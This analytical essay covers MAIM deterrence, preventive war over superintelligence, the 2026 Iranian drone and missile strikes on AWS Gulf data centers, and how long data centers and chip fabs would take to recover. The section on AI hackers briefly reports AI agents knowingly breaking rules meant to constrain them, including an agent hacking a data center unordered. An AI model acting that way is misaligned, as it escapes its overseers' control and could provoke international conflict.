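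If American spies missed a powerful new design in a Chinese lab, the United States might do nothing until it was too late. If they saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a superintelligence project, the United States might sabotage something harmless and provoke retaliation. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each government suspects that the other is about to attack and decides to go first. Spying could make this worse, because stolen files that show a rival's progress would also help the thief catch up. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, similarly warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier commentary on MAIM.

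Even with good intelligence, a government would not know when to act, because AI improves gradually, with no signal as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would decide that the United States had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting the threshold at a recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation on its own. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI work, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections.

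They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the power grid. But this comparison makes MAIM look more workable than it is, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while the share of AI research done by AI is rising gradually inside private companies. A rival government would have to judge from patchy evidence when AI had gone from doing most of the research to doing all of it.

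Hendrycks and Khoja's more general reply is that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. Governments would spy on each other and misread what they found even if nobody had written a theory of deterrence. That is true, but a misreading does more harm when a government has already prepared an attack and promised to carry it out.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, turn the problem into a condition that could be checked. Both work at MIRI, and a future they call "Threat of Sabotage" is one of four that they describe. They define breakout time as the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the level of AI that other countries will tolerate. Their condition for a stable standoff amounts to

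time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Inspections would help countries detect violations sooner. To lengthen breakout time, Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could dismantle data centers and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Such a deal would eliminate some of the facilities that a war would destroy. But if AI systems that can do AI research already existed, a country might break out quickly even with few chips. Governments might then have to delete those systems too, which would be hard to verify. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this future as high, the same as in a future where the United States races for superintelligence in a national project.

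### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that attacks would stop a determined country. A developer could recover from a cyberattack, rebuild a ruined data center or move its training elsewhere. Future projects might spread their training over many sites or hide some of them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr say that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

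Epoch AI's data give this some support, since an attacker who destroyed all 86 sites in its database would still leave more than half of the world's AI compute. But MAIM is meant only to stop one dangerous project, which might run at only a few sites. A government whose project lost those sites could take over computers that were being used for something else, so an attack on a few data centers would be more likely to delay the project than to end it.

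Hendrycks and Khoja think the defenders' position is worse than their critics assume. They describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, and they say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses only by diverting time and money from improving its AI. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) adds that a rival has many ways to hold back a country's AI without touching the chips, since data centers also need electricity, water and skilled workers.

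These weaknesses may not last. Barnett and Scher point out that victims learn what to fix from each act of sabotage, so an attacker could eventually run out of methods. They also note that security has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, yet poor enough for a rival great power to get in. A government seems unlikely to keep its security in that range on purpose, particularly after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

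### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Even if sabotage usually works, a country might still race, because the worst it can expect is to lose a project that it would also lose by giving it up. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this objection, and Abecassis similarly argued that an attack wouldn't hurt a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $500 billion and the government values success at $10 trillion. If sabotage works 90% of the time, the project still has an expected value of $1 trillion, twice its cost. To deter the government, sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time, or racing would have to bring some further punishment.

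Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a race. A government that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection. If protection added another $500 billion in the example, sabotage would need to succeed only 90% of the time to make the project a bad bet, though the protection would also make sabotage harder. Early, limited attacks would show how alarmed the rival was, and a country that ignored them and kept fortifying its data centers would make its intentions clear to everyone.

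Rivals also might not believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would have to weigh that risk before attacking a major American project, and a missile strike would be riskier still. Wildeford and Delaney also observed that governments regarded training AI as normal business and bombing data centers as unthinkable. Bombing them has become less unthinkable since Iran attacked data centers with drones in 2026. But Iran was already at war, and MAIM would require a country to attack in peacetime.

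Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. Critics at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja say those words better describe the bid for dominance, and they defend sabotage as self-defense. They also reject the comparison with MAD that many critics rely on. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

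That answers some of the objections about retaliation, but it also means that MAIM relies on striking first. Mazarr considers this the opposite of what kept the Cold War peaceful, when neither side could gain by attacking because the other could always hit back. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A more resilient industry would also lose less compute in a war. But Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as a possible sign of a bid for dominance, so construction that reassures one government could alarm the other.

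The countries making these "mutual" threats also have very unequal amounts to lose. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so China would lose far less if the two countries began attacking each other's data centers. Russia would have even less to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

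Game theorists disagree about whether restraint is possible. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does. In this game, the United States and China would gain the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the game less stable.

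Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a trust dilemma instead, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Given these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff for racing alone so low because they think the winner of a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI and the end of its own democracy. A government that dismissed those dangers might value winning at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

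### Why a weakening country might attack

A country launches a preventive attack to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, without any sign that the rival is about to attack. Such attacks are puzzling because war kills people and destroys wealth, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon gave an explanation now known as the commitment problem. A rising country can promise to treat its rival generously later, but once it is strong enough, nothing will force it to keep the promise. The rival knows this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

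A simplified version fits in one line. Give everything in dispute a value of 1. Let *p*₁ be the weakening country's chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its chance later, after the rival has grown stronger. Let *c* be what a war would cost it, and *g* the value of anything the rival can hand over now and not take back. Fighting now is worth *p*₁ − *c*. Waiting is worth at most *g* + *p*₂, because a stronger rival has no reason to offer more than its opponent could win by fighting. The weakening country does better by attacking if

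*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c* + *g*.

The loss of power has to be larger than the cost of the war plus whatever the rival can concede in advance. The table uses a 50% chance of winning now, a concession of 0.1 and a war cost of 0.2, except in the last row, where a nuclear war would cost twice the value of everything in dispute.

| What the weakening country expects | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
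|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning will fall to 40% | 0.30 | 0.50 | Wait |
| Its chance of winning will fall to 5% | 0.30 | 0.15 | Attack |
| There is an even chance of a fall to 5% and of no fall at all | 0.30 | 0.38 | Wait |
| Its chance will fall to 5%, but an attack has a 10% chance of causing nuclear war | 0.10 | 0.15 | Wait |

The speed of a country's decline matters as much as its size. Suppose the country's chance of winning a war fell from 50% to 5% over nine years, by five percentage points a year. It could always wait one more year and still fight on nearly the same terms, so its rival could keep it at peace with a concession worth slightly more than 0.05 each year. If the whole fall came within a few months, the rival would not have time to compensate for it with gradual concessions. A recursion would therefore be much more dangerous than the steady progress that Mazarr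 expects.

Doubt makes war less likely. With the numbers in the table and no nuclear risk, a country gains from attacking only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the collapse in its power is coming. The false alarms Arnold describes would therefore have to be very convincing to lead to an attack.

### Whether a state would strike a nuclear-armed rival

Past proposals for preventive strikes give some reason to worry. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with until 1964. Governments have attacked the weapons programs of countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States has in Iran,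 but a strike on American or Chinese data centers would be much riskier because both countries have nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman argue that leaders might attack a rival's AI project despite the risk of nuclear war. If superintelligence could cancel out a country's nuclear deterrent, allowing a rival to build it would be as dangerous as a war. Leaders might think they could keep an attack limited by using cyberweapons or conventional missiles against data centers and chip factories. They could also hope that the United States would hold back because it wouldn't want a nuclear war either. Katzke and Futerman add that good security would not make an American project safe, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing the results.

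For this argument, Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority and that governments know it. They borrow both assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and they don't defend either one. They aim to show that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments currently believe the second. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. China doesn't yet seem determined to race toward it. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, especially when an attack might not end the rival's program.

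But they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In the table, that would move the government from the third row, where it is unsure and waits, to the second, where it is sure and attacks. It would still have to believe that nuclear war was unlikely, because with those numbers an attack stops making sense once the chance of nuclear war exceeds 7.5%.

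In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for RAND and also concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study presents an uncomfortable choice, because teaching officials how powerful AI might become could itself make an attack more likely.

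Burdette and Demelash also found that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. In MAIM, by contrast, the country that is behind attacks the leader. Who attacks first affects how much compute a war would destroy. If the United States had AGI first and attacked Chinese data centers to stay ahead, it would be hitting a country with only a tenth of the world's AI compute. The loss would be far larger if China retaliated against American data centers or Taiwan's fabs.

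China could also blockade Taiwan instead of striking the American mainland. A blockade would be less likely to bring nuclear retaliation, but it would leave the chips already in American data centers untouched. It would suit leaders who feared losing a long race, but it would be nearly useless against recursive self-improvement that was already under way and could finish on those chips. The faster the threat seemed to be growing, the stronger the case for attacking data centers directly. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, and once a war had begun, strikes on data centers would be a smaller step.

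### What happens in war games

Nobody has observed two great powers racing to superintelligence, but people have simulated it in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. The game typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers have grown more worried about this over time. Katzke and Futerman, citing the developers' own paper, say that runners-up regularly end up in direct military conflict. In the games, disruptions to the chip supply tend to slow AI without stopping it, and to make the world less stable.

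These games are weak evidence of how likely a war is. The players know that transformative AI is coming because the game is about it, whereas real officials may never be so sure. The players also don't have to live with the results of a nuclear war. The games are better at showing how a war could start, especially how quickly a government can convince itself to attack once it believes the race will have a single winner.

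*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures would help give officials time to discover that they had misread a rival.

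### What AI hackers change

AI models have become much better at hacking since Hendrycks and colleagues published their strategy in March 2025. This makes the less drastic steps on the escalation ladder easier to take. A government that can disrupt a training run with AI-assisted hacking has less need to fire missiles. More governments can do this because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. With a dozen possible attackers, a developer might not know who was responsible and could blame the wrong country.

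A country whose data center is attacked might blame another country when no government was involved. AI agents sometimes knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, according to Rendall and colleagues, who cite an investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese data center on its own, Chinese officials might well take it for the start of a sabotage campaign. The agreed escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose doesn't cover attacks that nobody ordered.

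AI can also find and repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them, and the country with the best AI should be best at this. That is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the trailing country being able to hack the leader. Mazarr similarly warns that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent the attack. A government that expected to lose its ability to sabotage a rival's AI would have reason to act early, when it knew least about what the rival was building, because if it waited too long, missile strikes might be its only remaining option.

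## What happens when data centers are attacked

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. According to The Stack, this was apparently the first physical attack on a giant cloud company's data center. Nobody has yet bombed a major AI data center, so the Gulf strikes are the best available evidence of how one would fail and how long it would take to recover.

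### The strikes in the Gulf

AWS rents computers to businesses, which run their websites, payment systems and databases on them. It groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Each of the two Gulf regions had three zones.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran struck back at Gulf states that host American bases. Amazon kept a public log of what happened to its data centers (AWS 2026). On the afternoon of March 1, what Amazon at first called "objects" hit one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. Amazon's other two availability zones in the region kept working, and the company said that customers who had spread their systems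 across several zones were not affected.

About 17 hours later, a second Emirati zone lost power after a drone strike. A zone in Bahrain lost power at almost the same time, after a drone came down near the building without hitting it. Amazon reported structural damage and power failures, and said water from firefighting had ruined more equipment.

By March 3, at least 25 of Amazon's services in the Gulf were down and 34 more were running badly (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, 2026). Businesses that reported outages included three large Emirati banks, payment companies, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem (Christian, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, 2026). Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas,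 *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

Reuters reported a second disruption to AWS's Bahrain region later in March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes another strike, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple by name. In April the region lost a second zone and went completely offline.

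The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then said that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain, in retaliation for American bombing of an unfinished Iranian nuclear plant (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, 2026). BTW Media found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. Bloomberg later saw damage at two sites in satellite images, but the images don't show how severe the damage is (Drecksler, *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*, 2026). Customers noticed no difference because Amazon's Bahrain region was already down.

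### Why nearby backups failed

Amazon's main storage service is designed to keep working if any one zone is lost, and it did so on March 1 when the first Emirati zone failed. After the second failed, many attempts to store or retrieve files failed too. Customers couldn't start new machines anywhere in the region, although those already running in the third zone mostly kept working. The control panel that customers use to manage their systems also stopped working properly when they needed it to move their data out.

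Three zones provide enough redundancy if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being down in a given month. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two are down in the same month is about 0.03%, or once in 280 years. This calculation doesn't hold if an enemy attacks several sites in the same campaign, because the failures are then related.

Distant backups worked much better. Careem moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. But AWS leaves customers to arrange their own remote backups, and not all of them had. Christian explains that some couldn't legally switch to a working region abroad, because government agencies, banks and hospitals often have to keep their data inside the country.

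Amazon's engineers recovered some services by changing the software. By March 3, customers in the Emirates could store and retrieve new files, but retrieving many of the older ones depended on repairing the damaged buildings. Amazon's estimate of how long that would take grew from several hours on the first day to at least a day on the second. At the end of April, it told customers that restoring normal operations in both regions would take several months, and it stopped charging them in the meantime.

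On September 15, Amazon said it could not restore any data or systems that existed only in the Bahrain region or only in the first Emirati zone to be hit. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, calls this a permanent loss of customer data. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

Amazon said in its notices that it was still trying to recover the other two Emirati zones and replacing damaged equipment there, and that it would give an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) goes further than those notices and makes it sound as if Amazon had abandoned the sites altogether. By mid-November, Amazon had posted no further public news about either region.

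Those six months reflect more than the time it takes to repair a data center. Iran attacked Bahrain repeatedly, and few companies would install expensive new machines where missiles might land. Amazon also had less reason to hurry once most of its customers were using its data centers in other countries. A company that lost its main sites and had no spare capacity elsewhere would work much faster, but it might face the same danger of further attacks until the war ended.

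### What the war did to AI

Epoch AI says the data centers that Iran hit were ordinary ones, not AI data centers, and that Iran also attacked an ordinary Oracle site. The main threat to AI in the region was from Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a huge complex under construction for OpenAI and others.

The plan, announced in May 2025, was for a complex that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, with OpenAI taking a fifth of the capacity. By September 2026 the plan had stalled and OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the only reason. But another developer, Pure Data Centre Group, paused its investments in the region because of the uncertainty, Tech Newsday reports. The threat of attack alone can evidently stop some data centers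 from being built.

In April, Epoch AI concluded that a long war in the Gulf probably wouldn't slow the worldwide growth of AI computing much. Few of the world's AI data centers were ever likely to be in the Gulf. Most are in the United States, where natural gas prices had barely moved. The country produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at full capacity, so buyers in Europe and Asia couldn't bid up the American price.

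Energy is also a small part of what AI chips cost to make and run. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI thought power prices in Asia would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten fabs there, whereas gas prices in the region had risen about 70%. An Nvidia H100 uses roughly $1,000 worth of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000, so the owner of a finished data center would keep it running even if power became much more expensive. Chipmakers could also outbid most other users for scarce helium.

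Epoch AI was more worried about data centers that companies had planned but not built. An energy shortage that raised total costs by 10–20% could lead companies to cancel some projects in Europe and Asia, though the United States might host the same chips instead. The war could also cut off investment from the Gulf states, which have reportedly put up to $300 billion into AI. They invest tens of billions of dollars a year, while the industry's total spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

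The forecast has held up so far. Fighting resumed in July, yet Amazon alone still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. But Epoch AI assumed that the war would not escalate dramatically or spread to other parts of the world. The forecast depends on the fighting not reaching the Asian fabs or the American data centers, and a war between the United States and China could reach both.

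### An attack on the main AI data centers

Kahn (2026) quotes an analyst, Winter-Levy, who expects attacks on data centers to become more common as AI grows more important, including outside the Middle East. China has a far larger arsenal than Iran, but American data centers are much farther from China than Bahrain is from Iran, and there are many more of them. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold on average roughly half a percent of the world's AI compute each, though the biggest hold several times that. A successful attack on one giant site could ruin a company's most important project and still leave nearly all the world's AI chips untouched.

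The world could easily replace the chips in one site as long as the fabs survived. At the pace of growth that Epoch AI expected for 2026, two or three days of chip production would refill an average site, and four to six months of production would refill all 86, if every new chip went there. Chipmakers would have to divert those chips from customers who had already ordered them.

The new chips would also need data centers to house them. An industry growing this fast always has many under construction, so companies could put some replacement chips in buildings that were nearly ready. Companies can also build data centers very quickly when they have the parts. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an old appliance factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, using gas turbines on trailers to supplement the grid.

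Power equipment could delay new data centers for longer. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two to four years for one. New grid connections can take just as long, because the local utility may have to build lines and substations first. Epoch AI mentions that a shortage of suitable sites with grid connections limits how easily projects could move to the United States.

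| What a site has lost | Rough time to replace it | What could shorten or lengthen the wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Weeks to months | Much longer if the fabs have stopped too |
| Building and cooling system | Several months to two years | Shorter if another building is nearly ready |
| Large transformers | Two to four years | Shorter if other projects can give up theirs |
| Grid connection | Often several years | No wait if the old connection still works |

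These are peacetime figures, and a government at war could shorten some of the waits by ordering factories and utilities to put data centers first. It might instead decide that hospitals and weapons factories needed the transformers more. Companies could probably find spare equipment within months if only a few sites were lost. But if an attack destroyed dozens of sites and parts of the grid, everyone rebuilding would compete for the same transformers, and the wait could stretch to years.

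A ruined site may still be the best place to rebuild, since it could have a working grid connection that would take years to get elsewhere. But the enemy would have already shown it could hit that site, and the Gulf experience suggests that companies would hesitate to rebuild there until the fighting ended.

The Gulf strikes were also easier to recover from because Amazon could tell its customers to move their workloads to unattacked regions in Europe, the United States or Asia. If an attack destroyed a large share of American AI compute, the rest of the world would have far too few chips to take over the work, and companies would have to ration what remained. Haranas quotes an AWS partner who already considered computing capacity scarce in September 2026.

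### What happens to the models

An AI company could lose a data center without losing the models that ran in it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. Companies also run their most popular models in several data centers, so other copies would already exist.

A model still in training would be more at risk. Developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, at regular intervals so they can resume after a breakdown. If they sent one to a distant site every day, an attack would destroy at most a day's work, though they would still need to find enough chips to continue. If they kept every checkpoint in the same place, they could lose the entire run, much as some of Amazon's customers lost everything they had stored only in Bahrain. Training data and the records of old experiments take up far more space than a model,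 so a company is less likely to have copied all of them.

Each additional copy of a model gives thieves another chance to steal it. A company that worries mainly about spies will therefore keep its best model in as few places as possible, but this makes the model easier to destroy with missiles. The company could protect against both threats by encrypting a few distant copies and storing the keys separately, which would cost very little compared with a data center.

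### What protection would cost

Companies can protect their computing capacity by keeping spare machines at other sites. The amount they need depends on how many sites they have. If a company has *n* equal sites and wants full service after losing *k* of them, it has to build

*n* / (*n* − *k*)

times the capacity it normally uses. With three sites, surviving the loss of one takes 50% more capacity than usual, and surviving the loss of two takes three times as much. With ten sites, surviving the loss of two takes only 25% more. Dispersal therefore makes insurance cheaper, though each extra site needs its own land, staff and grid connection.

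While AI companies are short of chips, they are unlikely to keep many idle as insurance. They could still limit their losses by spreading chips across sites. A company with ten equal sites would lose only a fifth of its capacity if two were destroyed. This works well for answering users, because a single group of chips can handle each request and another group elsewhere can take over. Training is harder to spread out because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and long distances delay those exchanges, leaving chips idle. Developers can have distant sites exchange updates less often, but this may make training less efficient, and fast links between sites also cost money.

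Burying data centers would be much more expensive than building them above ground, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to take several times as long. A company that waited years for a bunker would fall far behind its competitors. Even a buried data center would need electricity from outside and a way to get rid of its heat.

The Emirati government is nevertheless considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. These make more sense in the Gulf than in most places, because investors there now need persuading that a data center won't be bombed. Elsewhere, companies have so far had little commercial reason to pay for such protection. But Christian expects cloud customers to spend more on backups in distant regions and to start considering the risk of war when they choose where to store their data. For governments, a reserve of large transformers would be cheaper than a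 bunker and would also be useful after storms.

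## How long chip manufacturing would take to recover

A company that loses a data center can order more chips and install them somewhere else. If the chip factories are destroyed too, it has to wait until someone builds new ones. Published estimates of that wait range from 20 months to 15 years or more, largely because they measure different things.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites both figures. The 20 months come from a report on how long other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. The essay gives none of the report's assumptions, but catching up usually means that Samsung or Intel could make a chip as good as TSMC's, not that they could make as many. Redesigning a chip for another foundry and getting it into production also takes about 20 months. That makes 20 months a reasonable estimate of when the first good replacements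 would appear, but supply would take much longer to return to normal.

The 15-year figure comes from a 2022 newsletter discussion, which predicted that the world's output of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s and stay there for perhaps that long. Losing Taiwan's fabs wouldn't be enough to cause this. Vision of Humanity has estimated that Taiwan makes 20% of all chips and 37% of logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, so almost two-thirds of logic production is elsewhere. Output would fall as far as predicted only if fabs in other countries also stopped because they couldn't get Taiwanese materials and parts. The prediction's author did assume this, and also that engineers elsewhere would need decades to relearn what TSMC's engineers know. Both problems are real, but suppliers would have 15 years to build new plants outside Taiwan. The prediction also predates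 TSMC's production in Arizona, as one reader pointed out.

BCG and SIA (2021), a consulting firm and the American chip industry's trade association, estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Unlike the 20-month estimate, this one is for replacing the volume of production, and it covers older kinds of chips as well as the most advanced. It makes little allowance for a war that also disrupts equipment makers and suppliers in other countries.

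Money is probably the easier part of rebuilding. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projected $2.3 trillion of private investment in fabs worldwide from 2024 to 2032, or about $250 billion a year. But there is more to replace now than in 2021, so if three years was the minimum then, it is unlikely to be enough now. TSMC's capital spending reached $41 billion in 2025, according to Stratechery, and could reach $64 billion in 2026 (James, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, 2026).

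*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) estimates that restoring advanced logic production "from zero" would take decades. The world would be starting from zero only if it lost Samsung's and Intel's fabs and TSMC's Arizona fab as well as those in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* gives an estimate of at least 20 years for the United States to become independent of Taiwan and China. The United States could replace lost chips much sooner with help from South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The same article quotes Scott Huang, a researcher at the bureau that runs Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, who thinks a single missile hitting a key plant there could stop new iPhones for three years. It takes about the same time to build one fab.

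### Moving chips to another factory

The fastest way to get AI chips after losing Taiwan would be to make them in existing fabs elsewhere. But each foundry has its own rules for how small the parts of a chip can be and how close together they can sit, so engineers would have to lay out a TSMC chip again and test the new version before Samsung or Intel could make it. This usually takes 12 to 18 months. Nvidia has used Samsung before, for its 2020 gaming chips, while TSMC made its biggest data center chips.

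The new foundry then needs masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern for each layer of the chip. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of them, and making a full set takes two to three months. The first wafers then spend three to four months in the fab. Together with the earlier work, these steps take 17 to 25 months. They take longer if the first wafers reveal a design error, because engineers must then replace some of the masks and wait for new wafers.

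The foundry also has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. In a simple model, a process leaves *D* defects per square centimeter at random, and a single defect ruins a chip. The yield of a chip with an area of *A* square centimeters is then

*Y* = e^(−*AD*).

With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90% of 1-square-centimeter phone chips would work, but only 45% of 8-square-centimeter AI processors. With 0.3 defects per square centimeter, those yields would fall to 74% and 9%. Designers can rescue many large chips by switching off the faulty parts, but a process that is good enough for phones may still be nearly useless for AI.

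TSMC's early results in Arizona require careful interpretation. Its head of American operations said in 2024 that yields there were about four percentage points higher than in comparable Taiwanese fabs. But Patel and colleagues note that most of the early Arizona chips measured around 1 square centimeter, while a fab in Taiwan was making Nvidia processors of nearly 8 square centimeters. TSMC had also been running the process in Taiwan for more than two years before bringing it to Arizona.

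Samsung and Intel would start with less mature processes. A foundry commonly needs a year or more to raise yields on a new process, though it can do some of this work while customers are still redesigning their chips. Samsung or Intel could realistically begin large shipments of AI chips about two years after the loss of Taiwan.

### Building new fabs

The surviving fabs couldn't replace everything Taiwan makes, so companies would have to build more. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC's builders put up the shell, then install the clean room with its power, water and gas systems, and finally connect the chipmaking machines. BCG and SIA put the time to build a fab and start commercial production at two to four years. Some fabs take five years or more, according to Supply Chain Connect's *Working Toward More Resilient Wafer Fabrication*.

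TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, was one of the faster ones to build. Construction began in April 2022, the building was ready in about 20 months, and volume production started at the end of 2024. But Kumamoto makes older and simpler chips. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three and a half years, from April 2021 to the end of 2024. Machines were due to start arriving at the next Arizona fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026), and TSMC is targeting volume production there in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). TSMC therefore expects to need roughly a year to install and tune the machines.

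A government could shorten part of the recovery. American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, and Congress could waive many of them in an emergency. Some delays also come from a lack of demand. Intel has postponed its Ohio fabs from 2025 to 2030 or later, largely because it was short of money and customers. After the loss of Taiwan, chip designers worldwide would want Intel's output.

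Production of lithography machines would be harder to speed up. ASML takes about 18 months to build an extreme ultraviolet machine and makes around 60 a year, with plans for about 80. By a rough count, it has shipped between 350 and 400, and TSMC owns perhaps half, nearly all of them in Taiwan. Replacing about 200 machines at 70 a year would take almost three years even if ASML sold only to TSMC, and Samsung, Intel and the memory makers would be competing for the same machines.

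Companies could put up the buildings while ASML made the lithography machines. Making the machines would be the slowest physical step, at about three years, and installing the last of them and raising yields would take about one more. Regaining Taiwan's leading-edge output would therefore take about four years at best.

If Taiwan's engineers were lost, training would be even slower. A fab needs 3,000 to 6,000 people, most of them skilled technicians, according to BCG and SIA. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, but 87% work in Taiwan and only about 11,000 work elsewhere. Even if all of those 11,000 worked in fabs, they could staff only two to four fabs. When TSMC prepared its first Arizona fab, it sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training. It couldn't do that if it lost its operations in Taiwan.

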